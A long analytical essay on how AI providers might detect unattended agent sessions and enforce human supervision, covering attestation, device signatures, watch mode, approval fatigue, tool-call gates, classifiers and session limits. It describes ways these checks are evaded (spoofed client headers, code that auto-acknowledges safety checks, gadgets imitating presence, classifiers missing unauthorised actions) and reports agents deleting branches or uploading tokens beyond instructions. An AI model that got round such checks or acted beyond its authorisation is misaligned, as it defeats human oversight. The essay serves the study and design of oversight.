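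The independence assumption is also optimistic. Calls in one session usually share a system prompt, a set of tools and most of their history, so a detector that errs on the first call is likely to err on the rest. If errors within a session were perfectly correlated, the detector would wrongly stop 1 per cent of supervised sessions and catch 5 per cent of autonomous ones, however long they ran. A real detector would fall somewhere between full independence and perfect correlation.

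All of this requires the provider to know which calls belong together. Otherwise, it can only refuse the flagged call, and the scaffold can send the request again. An autonomous run of 200 calls would be refused about ten times and continue. Anthropic says it has "no reliable way" to link separate API requests into sessions.

Linking requests from the same task is easy when a basic scaffold resends the full record each round, because consecutive requests begin with the same long passage. But many scaffolds shorten the record to save money, or hand parts of the job to other agents that start with an empty history, and a customer may split a task deliberately. The provider could count alarms by account instead, but a company with a thousand agents on one account would soon reach any threshold even if people were watching all of them. It could also require a session number with each request.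 Chocron and colleagues assume that providers' logs contain such identifiers, but on the open API the customer's software would have to supply them honestly.

### Checking which program is calling

Anthropic can link requests from Claude Code because it controls the program. A provider could try to extend this advantage through *client attestation*, which requires each request to carry evidence that it comes from an approved, unmodified program. Anthropic's dispute with the makers of other coding tools in 2026 shows how these checks work in practice.

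Anthropic sells Claude through flat-rate subscriptions and through the API, which charges by the amount of text processed. Independent harnesses such as OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had let subscribers log in with their Claude plans. According to VentureBeat, these tools sent headers that made Anthropic's servers treat them as Claude Code. On 9 January 2026, Anthropic began rejecting them. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* (2026), a developer's blog post, reports that Anthropic gave no warning, only an error message that the login was "only authorized for use with Claude Code".

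The new checks also led to mistaken bans. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, acknowledged that abuse filters had automatically banned some accounts. A day later, Anthropic said it had lifted all known bans from the episode (PiunikaWeb, 2026). By then, users had found ways around the block. One developer had posted a patch that he expected to work "for a while". The OpenCode team added support for ChatGPT subscriptions and launched a $200-a-month plan that reportedly sent requests through a business API.

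Shihipar explained the restriction by saying that independent harnesses produced unusual traffic without the usage data that Claude Code reports back, which made it harder to fix bugs, set rate limits and help customers. Users suspected that the real reason was cost. One estimated that a month of heavy use on a $200 subscription could cost more than $1,000 at API prices. When the company imposed a further restriction in April, it cited demand that it could not sustain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers*. The company did not give safety as a reason for either restriction, and anyone who paid API prices could still run the same tools overnight with nobody watching.

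In March, after legal demands from Anthropic, OpenCode's maintainer removed the Claude subscription login and the imitated header. In April, Claude subscriptions stopped covering independent tools unless users paid extra. In May, Anthropic announced that it would bill "programmatic" use separately from ordinary conversation and coding. According to *Anthropic "pauses" token-based billing for its Claude Agent SDK*, the plan covered independent apps, Anthropic's kit for building agents, and a command that lets a script run Claude Code. Anthropic suspended the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to start.

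Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) says that all these uses continue to draw on subscription limits for now. An update of 7 October adds monthly API credits to some plans but doesn't change this arrangement for the Agent SDK or the command. The terms in Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* still forbid outside developers from offering Claude subscription logins in their own products without permission.

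The May plan came close to separating attended from unattended use, but it sorted requests by the program or command that sent them. An older rule in Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which apply in Europe, has the same limitation. It forbids using the consumer services through "automated or non-human means" without an API key or explicit permission, so a company that automates thousands of agents with an API key complies.

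### What client attestation can prove

A header is weak evidence because any program can copy it. A stronger method makes the client compute a value that an imitation cannot easily produce. Details of one such method emerged in spring 2026, when a packaging error exposed Claude Code's source code. Anthropic confirmed that human error caused the leak, according to the security company Trend Micro. Apidog, which sells tools for API developers, says the code adds a computed *hash*, a short string derived from other data, to each request just before it leaves the user's machine. Anthropic's servers then check the hash to confirm that the request came from the genuine program.

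This makes imitation harder but still possible. The program that computes the hash runs on the customer's computer, where a skilled person can reverse-engineer it. The provider can change the method with each update, but the imitators can adapt, much as they did within hours in January.

Even perfect attestation would identify only the program. Genuine Claude Code can be started by a script and run with approvals switched off. VentureBeat describes a popular plugin that can run unattended, feeding failures back to Claude until the code passes its tests. Anthropic's terms also allow companies to run the unmodified program in hosted sandboxes (isolated environments on remote servers), where it would produce a valid hash whether or not anyone was watching.

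Attestation would be more useful as support for other controls. A provider that can trust the client can also trust the client's session numbers and its reports of which actions it displayed and when someone pressed a key. That would solve the linking problem for the approved client. A provider could also remove auto-approval from the client it offers for its most powerful models.

The API is difficult to cover because its customers bring their own scaffolds. A provider would have to certify each customer's program or require everyone to use the provider's own. If that program were a coding client, it would be of little use to the customer-service, sales and finance businesses that also build on Anthropic's API.

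### What websites and employers can detect

Websites can observe agent behaviour that the model's provider never sees, such as mouse movements. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser for tasks such as filling in forms or reading Wikipedia. They compared these with recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) and with simulated traffic from simpler bots. Three detectors trained only to separate humans from bots misclassified 30 to 39 per cent of the agents as human. When the researchers added a separate category for agents, their detectors missed none, even when the agents replayed recorded human cursor movements.

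Choudhary and colleagues blame the earlier failures on using only two categories. But a fourth two-category detector, XGBoost, also caught every agent. They call its success coincidental because it relied on missing scroll and mouse events. Their own detectors, however, rely on much the same signs. The browser-control software did not produce a physical mouse's stream of small movements. The human and agent sessions also involved different tasks, which may have made them easier to separate.

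Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, avoided that last problem by giving humans, ordinary web crawlers and six kinds of agent the same instructions on a website they had built. They recorded request timing, the details of each encrypted connection, headers, and behaviour on the page. A simple classifier using all of this data identified every visitor type correctly. After only three requests, its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was just over 60 per cent. The perfect result also comes from a controlled site where no visitor tried to avoid detection.

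Both methods detect the software that operates the browser. If a customer watches an agent book her flight and is ready to stop it, the airline's website receives the same clicks as it would from an agent working alone.

An employer can look for AI agents on the computer itself. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a detector for agents that employees run on Windows machines without approval. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", an otherwise identical program that talks to a service without AI. An ordinary software installer, for instance, also connects to a remote server and runs commands. They tested 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, five times each, on one workstation. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin by mistake. Their detector, which also checks which service a program contacts, flagged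 none of the twins and found every agent in most runs.

Even so, it caught an intermittently running agent in only about one scan in three. For some providers, it could recognise a connection for just one to five minutes before Windows discarded its record of the provider's name. Canale and Soulis say their test is too small to rank detectors.

Their twin argument is stronger for supervision. A supervised session and an unsupervised one can use the same program, run the same commands and contact the same provider, so the identity of the service, which separated agents from other software in their test, would not separate these sessions. An employer could check whether someone had unlocked the computer or touched the keyboard, but the provider would know only if the employer reported it.

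### Tracing an agent through the provider's logs

Chocron and colleagues propose combining what the provider knows with what outsiders can observe. Suppose an agent is harassing a company's support staff. An authorised investigator puts an unusual reference code in a reply to the agent. The agent's scaffold passes the reply to the model, so the code appears in the provider's logs. The investigator then gives the provider the code and a narrow time window, and the provider searches its logs for the account that received the code.

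Reported detection is near-perfect when the agent's operator is not trying to hide. An operator who is trying to hide could rewrite incoming messages to remove strange codes. The investigator can instead use a distinctive combination of topic and tone, which the operator cannot remove without also removing information the agent needs. The method requires the provider to be honest and keep logs, and it cannot trace a model running on the operator's own machines.

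The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows why such tracing could help. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own evaluations. Hugging Face could not tell from the attack traffic whom to contact, and the link to OpenAI became clear only when the two investigations came together.

Tracing can identify the account behind an agent, but it can't show whether the agent was running autonomously, because the account holder may have been watching throughout. Tracing also starts only after someone has noticed the agent and found a way to feed it a marker, which is too late for the model to refuse.

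## Requiring proof that a person is present and attending

A provider could treat every session as autonomous until someone proves that a person is present, rather than looking for signs that nobody is supervising. Customers would then gain nothing by hiding an agent's traces, because a session without proof counts as autonomous. However, honest users would have to keep proving that they are present.

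"Proof of a human" can mean four different things. Suppose a sales manager's agent wants to email a customer.

- **Existence:** there is a real person behind the account.
- **Presence:** a person is at the device now.
- **Sight:** that person has looked at this particular email.
- **Understanding:** she knows what the email will do and would notice if it were wrong.

A useful supervisor needs understanding, but presence is much easier for a machine to check.

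### Signing a single tool call

WebAuthn is the web standard behind passkeys and physical security keys. Websites mostly use it for logins, but a provider could adapt it to approve one tool call at a time.

1. The manager registers her phone or security key with the provider. The device creates a secret key and gives the provider a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them.
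2. The model outputs a tool call to send the email. The provider's servers hold it back and compute a hash of its exact text, the session number, an expiry time and a random number that they will never use again.
3. The servers send this hash to the manager's browser as the *challenge*, the value that her device has to sign. The browser adds the address of the website that asked.
4. The device waits for a touch, which is the standard's *user presence* check. If the provider also requires *user verification*, the device asks for a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. It records each result in a one-bit flag.
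5. The device signs the flags together with a hash of the browser's record, which contains the challenge.
6. The provider checks the signature, the flags and the expiry time, and then releases that tool call and no other.

A valid signature is good evidence of presence, because it shows that someone who could unlock the manager's device did so before the short-lived challenge expired. It is weaker evidence of existence, because one person can register several devices, and software can imitate a security key and set both flags itself. The provider can exclude imitations by requiring a certificate that identifies the device's make, but many passkeys that synchronise between a user's devices do not supply one.

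The signature is tied to one email, so nobody can reuse it for another, but it doesn't prove that the person saw that email. A basic security key has no screen, and a phone's fingerprint prompt usually names only the website, so the email has to appear in an ordinary window. If the customer's software draws that window, it can display a harmless message while requesting a signature on a different one. Payments have a partial solution called Secure Payment Confirmation, in which the browser displays the payee and the amount and includes both in the data that the device signs. Tool calls would need a similar trusted display, though a forty-line script is harder to display usefully than a payee and an amount.

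The provider also loses control once it releases the call. The customer's scaffold could change the email before sending it, and only a mail service that checked the signature itself would detect the change. The signature also doesn't prove that the person understood the email, because someone who touches the sensor without reading produces the same signature as someone who has checked every word.

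### Credentials for people and for agents

*Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, describes a credential that an issuer, such as a government, would give to each person at most once. The holder could use it to prove to a website that she is a real person without revealing which one. It would not prove that she is supervising an agent, because she could present the credential and then leave the agent to act unsupervised.

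*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes signed tokens that a website can check to see who authorised an agent and what the agent may do. The tokens would help to assign responsibility when something goes wrong. But they are designed to let an agent act for someone who may be elsewhere, so a valid token is not evidence that anyone is watching.

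### OpenAI's watch mode

OpenAI's Operator was an agent that worked through a web browser. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a "watch mode" for websites where mistakes could do more harm, such as email services. On those sites, Operator paused automatically when the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task after returning.

When OpenAI later moved Operator to its o3 model, it listed watch mode as protection against the model's own mistakes and against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker uses text on a web page to trick an agent into following the attacker's instructions. ChatGPT agent took over Operator's functions in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), watch mode came on when the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the run. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*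 describes a similar feature in OpenAI's Atlas browser, whose agent would pause on certain sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching.

Watch mode resembled autonomy refusal because it responded to the user's absence rather than the content of the task. But it applied only in sensitive contexts, so a user could leave the agent to read public websites for an hour. It was also part of the product around the model, so OpenAI could remove it without retraining the model.

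OpenAI did not define inactivity in either system card. Its descriptions of watch mode include no test results, so they don't show how often the agent continued after a user had left, or how often it interrupted someone who was reading quietly. The software developer Simon Willison complained that Atlas's main defence against prompt injection seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent carefully at all times.

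OpenAI published more about confirmations, in which the model itself asks before it completes a purchase or sends an email. In a trial of 100 typical tasks without safeguards, Operator made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Five of them were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. With safeguards, across 607 test tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92 per cent of the cases that called for it. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90 per cent. That is close to the rate at which the model asked, so to get the same reduction in real use, users would have to catch nearly every mistake they were asked to confirm. The tests did not measure whether users noticed mistakes.

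The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry notes that certain tasks, such as checking out items in a shopping cart, needed the user's input, but that the agent could otherwise sometimes proceed when it asked for feedback and the user gave none. A system that required proof of presence would have to stop when the user did not respond.

OpenAI has since closed the products that had watch mode. Its *ChatGPT agent* help page still lists the mode, below a notice that the agent is no longer available. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working. The products' browsing functions moved partly to ChatGPT Work. PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent* reports that ChatGPT Work can stay active on a project for hours without ongoing supervision.

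OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says a task can continue after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone. The agent pauses when it needs information, a sign-in, or confirmation of a consequential action such as a payment. By default, users have to approve each new website, but they can turn this off. A second successor, described in OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, lets the user and the model see the same page. Neither guide mentions watch mode. The cloud browser can work on signed-in websites after the user has left, which is nearly the opposite of watch mode.

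OpenAI had warned in the ChatGPT agent card that it might revisit watch mode as other protections developed. The confirmations it kept have become more flexible. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI can quickly update its policy on when the model should ask for confirmation, and developers using the API can customise that policy. OpenAI therefore seems to have moved from requiring someone to be present throughout sensitive work to requiring someone to return to confirm particular actions.

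### What carmakers learned about inattentive drivers

Cars have a longer record of systems that stop, or warn that they will, when nobody is paying attention. Partial automation steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Under UN Regulation 79, which applies in Europe and elsewhere, a lane-keeping system must show a warning within 15 seconds of the driver's hands leaving the wheel and sound an alarm within 30. It must switch itself off within 30 seconds after the alarm starts. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, extends monitoring to where the driver is looking.

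The United States had no equivalent federal rule, so its road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), relied on its power to order recalls. In December 2023, more than two years into an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled over two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse by drivers. The remedy was a software update that added more prominent alerts and extra checks, and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were attentive. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it counted 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.

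NHTSA immediately opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Updated cars had continued to crash, and part of the remedy required owners to opt in and could easily be reversed by drivers. A presence check that users can switch off, as they can in most coding agents, has the same weakness.

In 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, announced a study of how drivers change as they get used to these systems. Twenty volunteers each drove a car with some automation for about a month. By the end, the drivers whose Volvo could control both steering and speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. Once used to the system, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they controlled steering and speed themselves.

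In 2024, IIHS reported on 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot switched on. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. About half came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, which kept most warnings from escalating. Escalations became less common after the first week, as drivers learned which responses would clear a warning. IIHS concluded that escalating reminders are good at changing behaviour but may not make people more attentive.

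Both samples were small, and neither study shows how many crashes the reminders prevented. Still, the studies suggest that any signal that is easy to give can become a habit. Some Tesla owners clipped weights to the steering wheel to imitate a hand, and in 2018 NHTSA ordered one maker to stop selling them. A gadget that moves the mouse could have fooled Watch mode in the same way. A camera that follows the user's eyes would be harder to fool, but it would put workers under close surveillance, and someone can stare at a command without thinking about it.

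A presence rule could be stricter for agents than for cars, because an agent can usually pause safely in an instant, whereas a car that switches off on a motorway creates a new danger. But looking up may help a programmer less than it helps a driver. The driver can see a stopped lorry, while the programmer may have to find one mistake in thousands of lines of text.

### Approval fatigue

A person does not have to continuously watch an agent that asks for approval before each action, but is interrupted often. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, and that repeated clicking leads to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

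The 93 per cent figure does not by itself show fatigue. If 93 of every 100 proposed actions were fine, a perfectly careful user would approve the same share. To tell careful approval from habit, Anthropic would need to know how often users reject the bad proposals, or whether they approve faster and more often as a session goes on.

Medicine offers better evidence about repetition. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians whose software reminded them about recommended care. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30 per cent with each additional reminder in the same patient visit. The study was observational, so visits with more reminders may differ in other ways. These clinicians were also ignoring advice, whereas a tired programmer accepts it, though both come to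 respond in whichever way is easiest.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. Mitchell and Ghosh had also worked on the paper that opposes fully autonomous agents. That paper recommends keeping some human control, which depends on people being able to use it. The new paper starts from the irony of automation, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the routine work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation, yet still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong.

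Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this worse because users are trying to finish their own task while also checking the agent's facts, judging whether each step is safe and keeping track of a long plan. People under that load tend towards *automation bias*, accepting a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

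They also raise a concern about training, where developers often treat approval as a sign that a model did well. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training can reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next reviewer less careful. An agent might even learn which failures its user is unlikely to inspect.

The position paper draws on earlier research and includes no new experiment. Its evidence that people take shortcuts with agents is more direct than its evidence that people's abilities decline. The evidence for decline comes partly from users' own accounts and from a brain-activity study of people writing essays with a chatbot, which is a different task from supervising software. The training loop is a plausible mechanism, but the paper does not demonstrate it.

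Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and the user must authorise each step in time. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. These are reasons to expect difficulty, but they do not rule out adaptation. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often, which suggests that some people learn to supervise differently.

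### Asking less often

The obvious response to approval fatigue is to ask for approval only when an action matters. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) argues that continuous human involvement would cancel the benefits of automation. It proposes moving approvals out of each application and into a separate service. The agent would send this service a request when an action was risky, the model was unsure, or a policy required approval. The service would find the right person, such as a manager or a compliance officer, and return that person's decision.

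Requiring signatures only for irreversible actions could save a lot of time. At five seconds each, signed approvals for all 200 calls in a session would take almost 17 minutes. At the rate of irreversible actions in Anthropic's API sample, only one or two of those calls would need a signature.

Reviewers might also pay more attention to each prompt if they saw fewer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search for weapons. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. If software removes most of the harmless prompts, a larger share of the rest will deserve a refusal, so by analogy reviewers should miss fewer of those that do. Nobody has shown an effect of that size for people who approve agents'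 actions. Cheng and Cheng present a design but do not measure how well reviewers perform with it.

Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this approach. They recommend setting out in advance what an agent may do without asking, and letting it finish a sensible unit of work before someone reviews the whole. But they doubt that better software is enough, so they also want employers to add breaks, rotate reviewers and drop output targets that reward quick approval. They would have reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such interventions made people less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers, though participants liked the most effective designs least. Providers competing for customers would therefore have a reason to leave those designs out.

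Selective approval also depends on the software that chooses which actions a person reviews, because the person can't reject an action that the software wrongly classifies as safe. The classifier that decides which actions Claude Code's auto mode can take without a prompt missed 17 per cent of a small set of 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. The classifier may still be better than a person who approves everything, but using it replaces most human supervision with another model's judgement.

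The share of actions that a person sees may then keep shrinking. Cheng and Cheng suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the system can perhaps automate those actions safely. But a tired reviewer who accepts everything would produce the same record as a careful reviewer of a reliable agent, so her inattention would lead the system to request her approval less often.

Planted errors could help distinguish these reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues propose inserting known mistakes into an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, and giving reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. The software would block the planted action even if the reviewer approved it. If a careful reviewer misses one planted error in ten and a careless one misses half, the careful reviewer would miss two in a row 1 per cent of the time and the careless one 25 per cent of the time.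 This comes closer to testing understanding than any signature does, but it works against the aim of asking less often. In a session with two real approvals, one planted error would raise the number of requests to three.

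## Tool-call gates and session limits

An approval requirement restrains an agent only if software holds the action until the approval arrives. A *tool-call gate* does this for individual actions. A *session limit* ends the whole run, or pauses it until a person returns, once the agent has used a set amount of time, steps, money or tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Both are meant to satisfy the third premise, a dependable halt at the line, without any change to the model.

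### How a gate holds an action

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to speed up a slow report, and the model proposes changing the company's live customer database.

1. The model outputs a tool call containing the command that would change the database.
2. A policy check compares the call with a set of rules and classifies it as allowed, blocked or in need of approval. In this company, any command that touches the live database needs approval.
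3. The gate stores the call without running it, and the model can do nothing in the meantime.
4. The programmer, or a second model that acts as a classifier, receives the command with some context and accepts or rejects it.
5. If the answer is yes, the software runs the command and sends the result to the model. If the answer is no, it sends a message that the command did not run, and the model can propose something else.

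The rules in step 2 may need to account for what the agent has already done. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines a policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, its path so far, the proposed action and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the action would break a rule. In the paper's example, an agent reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Either step may be harmless alone, so checking each step separately would miss a leak of confidential data.

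Whether an autonomy rule allows a tool call also depends on what happened earlier in the session. The working definition given earlier, for example, stops an agent after *k* uncovered actions since a person's last review. Ordinary access permissions can't express this rule, because they allow or forbid a type of action regardless of what came before. Kaptein and colleagues also point out that requiring human approval still leaves someone to decide when to ask and what to show the reviewer. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

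### Who performs the action

Cheng and Cheng observe that developers usually write approval steps into each application, so the gate runs on the customer's side. Whether a provider could run it instead depends on whose software performs the action.

According to OpenAI's integration guide, in ordinary function calling the customer's application receives the tool call, executes it and returns the output. OpenAI also supports remote tools connected through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for linking models to outside services. OpenAI's servers contact these tools themselves, but when approval is required, they first send the application an approval request.

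If OpenAI's servers make the call, they can wait for approval before touching the database. If the customer's software makes the call, OpenAI controls only its own replies. It could hold back a reply that contains a tool call, as in the signing scheme described earlier, but once it has sent that reply, it can only withhold the next one.

Withholding the next reply is more useful against long unattended runs than against single mistakes. Without further replies, an agent can't make new decisions, so it stops taking steps. But its last tool call may already have deleted the database or started a script that will run for hours.

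The provider can't tell who approved an action from the fact that the tool ran. The approval comes back from the customer's application, which could send it automatically.

### Confirmation fields in Google's and OpenAI's interfaces

Google and OpenAI sell models that can operate a computer by processing screenshots and proposing clicks and keystrokes. Both interfaces include a gate that relies on the customer's software to ask a person for approval.

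Google's Computer Use tool may attach a `safety_decision` to a proposed action, marking it as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation. Built-in policies cover payments, messages, new accounts, legal agreements and several other categories. Developers can switch some of these policies off, although Google warns that the model may still flag some actions for confirmation. The developer's code performs every action, so a "blocked" decision takes effect only if that code enforces it.

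When an action needs confirmation, the developer is supposed to ask the user. If she agrees, the developer's code sets `safety_acknowledgement` to true in the message that returns the action's result. Google therefore receives the acknowledgement only after the action has happened, and can't tell from the field whether the code asked the user.

The sample code in an earlier version of Google's guide waited for someone to type yes or no, and ended the loop if the answer was no. That version also stated that the terms of service prohibited developers from bypassing requests for human confirmation. The sample in the current guide prints an explanation and continues without waiting for an answer. It is presumably a placeholder, but an agent that used it unchanged would confirm every request itself.

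OpenAI's version attaches a list of `pending_safety_checks` to a proposed action. The customer's software lists the checks it accepts under `acknowledged_safety_checks` and returns them with a screenshot taken after the action. OpenAI's API reference page *Input Items* describes these as checks that "the developer", not the user, has acknowledged.

If the acknowledgement is missing, the API rejects the next request. A developer whose agent kept stopping with this error asked on OpenAI's developer forum how to make it ignore the problem and continue (*Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*). Another of his agent's warnings was about possibly malicious instructions.

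Some ready-made code removes the obstacle for such developers. The starter program in *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, a guide from Steel, which hosts browsers for agents, acknowledges every check automatically. The guide advises developers to change this setting before real use and require human approval for each check. OpenAI's own introductory sample is safer by default because it stops at any pending check unless the developer has added a way for a person to approve it.

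OpenAI's *Computer use* guide tells developers to treat confirmation policy as part of their product design, so each customer decides how meaningful confirmation is. A provider could make the acknowledgement more reliable by requiring the kind of device signature described earlier before sending another reply.

### Permission modes in coding agents

In Claude Code, the client program enforces the permission rules. Anthropic explains that instructions in the prompt can influence what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. The gate therefore doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it runs on the user's machine, under settings the user controls.

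In manual mode, the program asks before it writes a file or runs a command. In "acceptEdits" mode, it approves certain file operations without asking. In "auto" mode, a classifier replaces most of the questions, and in "bypassPermissions" mode, the program skips nearly all of them. Users can also write rules that deny particular tools, and Anthropic's documentation says these rules apply in every mode. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a user at a terminal can change modes during a session by pressing two keys.

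Another mode, "dontAsk", comes closest to limiting autonomy. According to Anthropic, the program denies any call that it would otherwise ask the user to approve. An unattended agent can then do only what someone has approved in advance. But the user has to choose this mode, and the program does not switch to it automatically when the user leaves.

Anthropic has moved its default in the other direction. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, from March 2026, noted that under the manual default, users couldn't start a large task and walk away because the agent kept asking for approval. In August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that auto mode's classifier would become the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. It remained optional for enterprise and API customers, but Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month.

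### Classifiers in place of people

Auto mode's classifier reviews tool calls before they run and tries to stop those that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic had logged such incidents in its own work. In one, the model deleted remote branches of a codebase after misreading an instruction. In another, it uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

The classifier has two stages, and the second rechecks calls that the first flags. gu-log (2026), a blog that summarises Anthropic's engineering post, gives the error rates with and without the second stage.

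| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls: share wrongly flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes: share missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms to about a twentieth and roughly triples the misses. In a session of 200 calls, the first stage alone would wrongly flag 17 on average, and the two stages together fewer than one. This trade is worth accepting because many users would probably switch the classifier off if they faced 17 false alarms. The 17 per cent miss rate is uncertain, because a sample of 52 is consistent with a true rate from about 9 to 30 per cent.

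BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much worse results from a separate stress test. The test's tasks put things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it was not allowed to change. Auto mode, running with Claude Sonnet 4.6, let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81 per cent) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones. Claude Opus judged which actions were authorised, with human verification.

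According to BestHub's summary, this does not contradict Anthropic's figure, because Anthropic used incidents from real work while the stress test deliberately looked for difficult boundaries. That seems right, but it means neither number is a general error rate. A company whose instructions to agents are often vague should expect results between the two. Both tests also used early versions of auto mode, which may have improved since.

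This kind of classifier judges whether an action fits the user's instructions, so even a perfect one would let an agent work all night as long as it stayed within them. To make the classifier limit autonomy, Anthropic would have to add a separate condition, such as a person's review after every ten uncovered actions.

### Actions outside the agreed format

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes tool protocols as explicit, machine-readable contracts that replace loosely worded prompts. A tool call is text that follows such a contract. The fixed format helps the scaffold carry out the right action and lets a gate detect the call.

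A tool-call gate covers only customers who use the official tool-call format, but text in any format can lead to an action. A student can paste a chatbot's commands into his terminal, and software can act on ordinary prose. In both cases, there is no tool call for the gate to hold. The provider could search prose replies for instructions, but advice meant for a person can be identical to advice that a program will carry out.

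Gates also check actions in less detail when one tool call contains many of them. OpenAI recommends letting its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, write short programs to operate the computer instead of issuing individual clicks. A single call can then include loops and conditions. The gate has to approve or block the program before it runs, even though the program's behaviour may depend on what is on the screen.

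OpenAI therefore advises developers to enforce permissions inside the environment where the program runs. For example, the function that sends an email could require approval each time the program calls it. That restores a check on individual actions, but the customer usually runs the environment. As models do more of their work by writing programs, a provider that counts tool calls will know less about what its customers' agents are doing.

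### What a session limit bounds

Session limits avoid some of these difficulties because they don't require anyone to judge individual actions. But each limit caps a different quantity and leaves others uncapped.

| Limit | What it bounds | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long the agent runs | The work it does per minute |
| Steps | The number of tool calls or replies | The number of actions in each step |
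| Tokens | How much text the model reads and writes | The effect of a short command |
| Spending | The bill | The work that a given sum buys, as prices fall |
| Consequential actions per approval | The number of effects that nobody has reviewed | The size of each effect |

OpenAI advises developers to set limits on steps, time or cost. One of its code samples allows six steps and another stops after 20 replies. The customer runs this code and can change both limits.

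A time limit may also fail to stop programs that are already running. In one OpenAI sample, the customer's software waits up to 30 seconds for a program to finish. OpenAI warns that this limits only the wait, and that the environment needs its own way to stop a program that runs too long. Similarly, if a provider cut off a session after 30 minutes, the exchange of messages would end, but any program already started on the customer's machine would keep running.

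Limits on tokens and spending are the easiest for providers to enforce, because providers already count both for billing. They can apply these limits to a whole account, whereas limiting the length of a session requires them to know which requests belong together. But an account's token use and spending are crude measures of autonomy, because closely watched agents use tokens too.

### A 30-minute cap

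Suppose Anthropic limited each turn in Claude Code to 30 minutes, after which a person would have to tell the agent to continue. That limit would be about 40 times the median turn, which lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's measurements, described earlier. It would have stopped fewer than one turn in a thousand at the start of October 2025, when the 99.9th percentile was under 25 minutes, and more than one in a thousand by early January 2026, when that percentile was over 45 minutes.

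A 30-minute cap would interrupt only the longest turns and leave nearly everyone alone, but those are not necessarily the turns in which the agent does the most. An agent could spend 25 of its 30 minutes waiting for a test suite to finish. The sales agent from the earlier example, which sent an email every 0.6 seconds, could send 3,000 before the cap took effect.

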